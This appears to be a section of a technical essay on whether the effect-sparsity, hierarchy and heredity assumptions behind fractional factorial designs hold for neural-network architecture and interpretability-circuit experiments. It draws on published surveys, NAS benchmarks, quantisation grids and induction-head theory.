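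## The assumption that few effects matter

The 24-run plan for six properties leaves most of the possible effects unmeasured. With 64 possible architectures there are 63 separate effects: 6 main effects, 15 two-factor interactions and 42 interactions of three or more factors. Twenty-four runs provide only 23 independent comparisons. Every sparse design has a shortage of this kind, and the case for accepting it rests on four premises:

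1. Only a few main effects are large, and even fewer interactions are (effect sparsity).
2. Effects that involve fewer factors tend to be larger (effect hierarchy).
3. Interactions occur mainly among factors that also have main effects (effect heredity). Weak heredity requires a main effect from at least one of the factors, and strong heredity requires it from all of them.
4. The response is on a scale where the effects of separate properties roughly add up.

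If all four principles hold, a well-chosen fraction recovers the effects that matter, because any effect aliased with a large one is probably close to zero. The principles come from experience rather than proof. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) describes them as what experimenters have learned over time about which effects matter, and uses them to choose between aliased effects. The reanalysis of the casting experiment relied on sparsity and heredity, and the spectral method for tuning networks also needs most effects to be near zero.

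### Evidence from published experiments

In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) tested the principles on 46 published two-level full factorial experiments, mostly from engineering, with 113 responses in total. Li identified active effects using Lenth's method, which estimates the noise from the effects themselves. The method sets aside effects far above the median size, then multiplies the median size of the rest by 1.5. An effect is active if it is larger than this estimate multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of effects, about 3.8 in a three-factor experiment.

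| Type of effect | Number tested | Active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

These data support hierarchy well, since the median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice as large as the median three-factor interaction. They support sparsity less well, since 41% of main effects were active, although experimenters probably tend to choose factors they already suspect matter. At these rates, an experiment on six properties would have on average 2.5 active main effects, 1.7 active two-factor interactions and 1.4 active three-factor interactions. The three-factor interactions are a concern for the mirrored Plackett–Burman design, where they partly mix with main effects.

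The evidence for heredity is strong. A two-factor interaction was active in 33% of cases when both factors had active main effects, in 4.5% when only one did, and in 0.48% when neither did. The rate for three-factor interactions ranged from 15% when all three factors had active main effects to 1.2% when none did.

These rates can help interpret an aliased estimate. In Sengupta's study of five changes to a language model, the largest two-factor interaction, between Muon and the hybrid, is aliased with the three-factor interaction among the gate, extra normalisation and experts. Muon and the hybrid both have clear main effects, so the rate for their interaction is 33%. Only two of the other three changes have clear main effects, so the rate for their interaction is 6.7%. If exactly one of the two interactions is active, it is about seven times as likely to be the one between Muon and the hybrid.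 This assumes that changes to language models behave like factors in a factory or laboratory.

One of Li's examples shows how heredity can fail. An engineer at a clutch manufacturer tested how seven factors affected the drag of a disengaged clutch. The grooving of the friction material had a main effect of only 0.07, compared with 3.01 for rotation speed, but it was involved in five of the nine active two-factor interactions. Its interaction with rotation speed was −0.91, so grooving increased drag at one speed and reduced it at the other. A screen that kept only factors with large main effects would have dropped grooving. Taking logarithms, a common way to make effects additive, increased the number of active two-factor interactions from nine to twelve.

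The survey's method can also miss real effects. If a circuit needs three properties at once, as in the earlier examples, a full factorial on those three gives seven effects of 0.25, so their median is also 0.25. Lenth's threshold is then 3.76 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 1.41, and none of the effects counts as active. Nearly half of Li's responses come from three-factor experiments. The survey is therefore good evidence about engineering measurements that vary smoothly, but it doesn't reliably show how often several factors must be right before anything happens.

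### Shares of variance in neural networks

Studies of neural networks often report the influence of each setting as a share of variance. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes a standard method, functional ANOVA, which divides the variance in performance into a share for each setting, each pair of settings, and so on, with all the shares summing to one. For a single setting $x_i$ and a response *y*, the share is

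$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{x_i}\left[\mathbb{E}(y \mid x_i)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the average response across the levels of $x_i$.

*This is SParTA* (2026) calculates these shares for 30 transformers that classify sprays of particles from collider experiments. Depth accounted for 44% of the variance in how well the models separated the classes, and three other settings together accounted for 28%. Interactions and unexplained variation made up the remaining 27% or so. The shares are approximate because six of the 36 possible combinations are missing, which leaves the settings slightly correlated.

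Main effects that explain nearly three quarters of the variance do not show that effects add, because a threshold can produce a similar figure. If a circuit forms only when two properties are both high, the two main effects and the interaction are all the same size, so the main effects account for two thirds of the variance even though neither property has any effect alone.

*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) provides the clearest evidence from language models against the assumption. It crossed a data-mixing ratio for bilingual training with two training settings. Main effects explained 84% of the variance in loss at 380 million parameters but only 12% at 1.43 billion, where interactions between pairs of factors explained 50%. The paper concluded that a few outlying runs explain only part of the change. None of the three factors is architectural, but a team that screened them on the smaller model would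 have seen almost no sign of the interactions that dominated in the larger one.

Other results also suggest that interactions can matter, including the one between depth and aspect ratio in Chavarro Polania's staged screen. *HyperSHAP* (2025) selected the two most important settings for tuning a model, once by functional ANOVA's main effects and once by a measure that also credits interactions. Tuning the second pair gave better results. *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example that violates heredity, in which two settings each have about a hundredth of a third setting's influence but together have about as much.

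### Tables of every architecture

Researchers who develop automatic searches for good architectures have trained every network in some small families and published tables of the results. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes two of these tables. NAS-Bench-101 covers 423,624 image classifiers, and *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) notes that each was trained three times, so the table also shows the variation between runs.

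The other table, *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), is a full factorial. Its networks repeat a small unit called a cell, which has six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations. This makes $5^6$ = 15,625 architectures. The main effects take 24 numbers to describe and the two-factor interactions another 240, leaving 15,360 for interactions of three or more factors. If those higher-order interactions were negligible, 265 well-chosen architectures would be enough to predict the whole table, apart from noise. Anyone could test this on the published accuracies without training a network.

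At least one high-order interaction must exist. One of the five operations, "none", removes the connection, and counting shows that 341 of the 15,625 cells have no route from input to output. Removing a connection may do little harm until the last route disappears, so its effect depends on several other choices.

Some results from these searches do support sparsity. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) found that the better architectures in three benchmarks tend to have particular operations in particular positions. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) fully trained 214 random architectures from another widely used family, and their accuracies ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%. The number of cells, which the researchers set by hand, mattered much more than the design of the cell, though perhaps partly because the family's designers had already left out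 bad options.

*BINAS* (2021) predicts a network's accuracy by adding separate contributions from its design choices. But the theorem behind its predictor assumes a form of independence between those choices, which is close to what a test of additivity would need to show. The nearly separable losses in the Sparse Transformer grid are no better evidence of additivity, because most of their regularity comes from the average loss.

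### An expected interaction that did not appear

*Mapping the Schedule × Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (Thomassen, 2026) used a large full factorial to test one interaction. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model takes up less memory. Many engineers believe that models trained with quantisation need a longer warmdown at the end of training.

The grid crossed three precisions (16, 8 and 6 bits), four warmdown lengths (0%, 10%, 33% and 50% of training), three learning rates and four model sizes from 15 to 100 million parameters. Each combination was run with five seeds, for a total of 720 runs. A warmdown of 33% was best at every precision and size. The result held in follow-up runs with a different optimiser and with nine times as much training.

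This is good evidence that engineers can tune the warmdown at 16 bits and reuse it at 6. It is weaker evidence that interactions are rare, because precision had little effect on its own. At 30 million parameters, going from 16 to 8 bits raised the loss by 0.0001 bits per byte and going to 6 bits raised it by 0.003, while omitting the warmdown raised it by roughly 0.03 to 0.04. By the heredity principle, a factor with such a small main effect would seldom have a large interaction.

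Thomassen then tried 4 bits, where the penalty for low precision is about ten times larger. The better warmdown now depended on model size. From 3 to 30 million parameters, neither 10% nor 33% was significantly better. At 50 and 100 million, 33% was better with all five seeds. A significant result at one size and not at another doesn't prove that the sizes differ, but here the advantage of 33% rose from −0.0010 at 30 million parameters to +0.0037 at 50 million, a change of nearly five standard errors.

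A team that tested only the first three precisions might have left this interaction out of its later designs, which would have been a mistake at 4 bits. The study's larger models are both deeper and wider, so the change cannot be attributed to any one architectural property.

### Responses with a threshold

All of these studies measured loss or accuracy. Interpretability scores may fit the assumption much less well, because a circuit can need several parts before it works at all, as an ordinary induction head does. Suppose a team scores this circuit from 0 to 1 in four architectures, with these invented results:

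| | Few heads | Many heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0 | 0 |
| 2 layers | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The main effect of depth is 0.5. Adding heads has no effect with one layer and an effect of 0.6 with two, so the main effect of heads and the interaction between heads and depth are both 0.3. Heredity holds, but hierarchy fails because the interaction is as large as the main effect of heads. If a property that does nothing were aliased with this interaction, it would appear to have an effect of 0.3.

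The problem gets worse as more properties are required. If a circuit forms only when *m* properties are all at their high levels, every main effect and interaction among them has the same size, $1/2^{m-1}$. With four required properties there are 15 effects of 0.125 each, and none stands out. The effects are therefore not sparse, even though only four of, say, ten factors matter.

Theory gives some support to the zeros in the one-layer row. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer must be far larger than a pair of layers to do this kind of copying on long texts. Their proof turns the task into a communication problem:

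1. One person holds the tokens that might have to be copied. Another holds the tokens in between, which mark the one to copy.
2. In a one-layer transformer, each key and value depends only on its own token and position. Everything that the first person's tokens contribute to the final prediction therefore fits into one weighted sum of values and one total weight per head.
3. The first person has to send these numbers without knowing which token the other has marked, so the numbers must preserve all of the tokens.

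The number of heads, multiplied by the length of their vectors and the bits per number, must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, this product needs to grow only with the logarithm of that length. The argument does not apply to smeared keys, because each key depends on two tokens and step 2 no longer holds.

The theorem does not rule out one-layer solutions for short texts or very large layers. Small one-layer models may therefore lack induction heads partly because training tends not to find them, and not only because of limits on what the architecture can represent.

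### When architecture changes the algorithm

An architectural property can also change how a network solves a task without changing how well it does so. Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Some networks learned what they call the Clock algorithm. It represents each number as an angle and combines the two by multiplication:

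$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. Other networks learned the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

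The direction of this average depends on the sum, but its length depends on the difference between the numbers. For some pairs the average is close to zero and carries almost no information, so the network needs several values of *w*.

Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and networks whose attention weights were fixed and equal tended to learn the Pizza. This makes sense because ordinary attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input, whereas equal weights can only average them. Both kinds of network could solve the task almost perfectly.

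The effect of attention in such an experiment therefore depends on which response is measured. It would be close to zero for accuracy and very large for a score of how closely a network follows the Clock. A network with a low Clock score could still have learned another circuit, so a team should measure both algorithms in every model. Any architectural experiment that looks only for the circuit found in the original model could miss other circuits in the same way.

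### Effects that reverse between tasks

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied two artificial tasks for which they knew the attention pattern a model had to learn. In the linear-map task, the model predicts each new bit by working out whether a fixed set of earlier bits, usually three out of 16, contains an odd number of ones. In the cellular-automaton task, each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. When there are many possible rules, the model also has to infer from the earlier rows which one applies.

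| Change to the architecture | Linear map | Cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no benefit, and failure at 8 or 12 layers | better with many rules, no benefit with one |
| 128 tiny heads at the same total width | still solves the task | slower, with a slightly higher final loss |
| MLP-Mixer in place of attention | learns about ten times faster | worse |

MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned way of mixing positions that doesn't depend on the input. This suits the linear map, where the right positions never change. The other architectures tested, including Mamba, did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

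Depth and attention type therefore have effects in opposite directions on the two tasks. Averaging over the tasks could make either property look unimportant, just as averaging over rotation speeds hid the effect of grooving. For circuits, an effect measured on one task is thus weak evidence about another, even in the same architectures. The failure of the deep models is less certain than the other results, because it is based on three seeds and 10,000 training steps, and an unsuitable learning rate at those depths might have contributed. Baherwani and colleagues also warn that both tasks use fixed positions, so circuits that depend on content, such as induction heads, may behave differently.

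Their results also contain thresholds. With 16 bits, models could learn the linear map for many sets of input bits, but with 32 they made almost no progress within 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns. Models also failed on the cellular automaton when each row had 512 cells, but learned it almost immediately once the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the correct cells. A score of zero can therefore mean that the model hasn't yet learned a pattern that its architecture could use.

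Seeds differed in the same all-or-nothing way. On a task that required repeating a string, some of the smaller Pythia models never gave the right answer with certain seeds, while the models with 160 and 410 million parameters succeeded with all ten seeds.

### Working around thresholds

A team can choose levels that avoid a known threshold. For example, comparing 2 layers with 4 leaves out one-layer models, which cannot readily form an induction head. But the team can then no longer use the experiment to explain why a second layer is needed, which may be the most interesting finding. The team also needs pilot runs to locate the threshold, which may move when another property or the length of training changes.

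Transforming the response does not always remove an interaction. In the invented table, both one-layer models score 0, so any transformation gives them equal scores. Any transformation that keeps the scores in order also leaves a gap between the two-layer models, so the interaction remains. A finer measure may not help either. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct token, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and found that it also jumped during training.

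When the response is the share of seeds that develop a circuit, a transformation can make the effects additive. Suppose the share is 50% in the baseline, 80% with either of two changes and 94% with both. The second change adds fewer percentage points than the first, but the odds rise from 1 to 4 with either change and to about 16 with both. Each change therefore multiplies the odds by about four, and the effects add on a logarithmic scale. Estimating the share reliably requires many runs per architecture. Another option is to measure how long each model takes to acquire the circuit. This requires frequent checkpoints, and if a model never acquires the circuit, the team learns only that the time exceeds the length of training.

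Adding runs in stages, as with a foldover, saves compute when the first results are clear. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) automates this by using the results so far to choose the next experiment. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes strong heredity, which would exclude all five of the clutch interactions that involved grooving. Working in stages also takes longer, because the team can't train all its models in parallel. The first stage may also reveal nothing. If a circuit needs five properties at once, only one of the 32 combinations produces it, and that combination may not be in the half trained first.

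A team can also look at which models have the circuit, instead of comparing average effects. This assumes that few properties matter, but allows them to interact in any way. Suppose the circuit in the 24-run plan needs high levels of depth, width and number of heads. It would form in three of the 24 models. One has only those three properties at high levels, another also has shared key/value heads, and the third has all six at high levels. These models share only the three required high levels, so the team could identify the requirements exactly.

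This method depends on every capable model forming the circuit. If each does so with 75% of seeds, all three will form it only 42% of the time. If the first model fails by chance, grouped-query attention would wrongly appear to be required, because the other two both use it. The team could check by retraining the first model's architecture with several new seeds.
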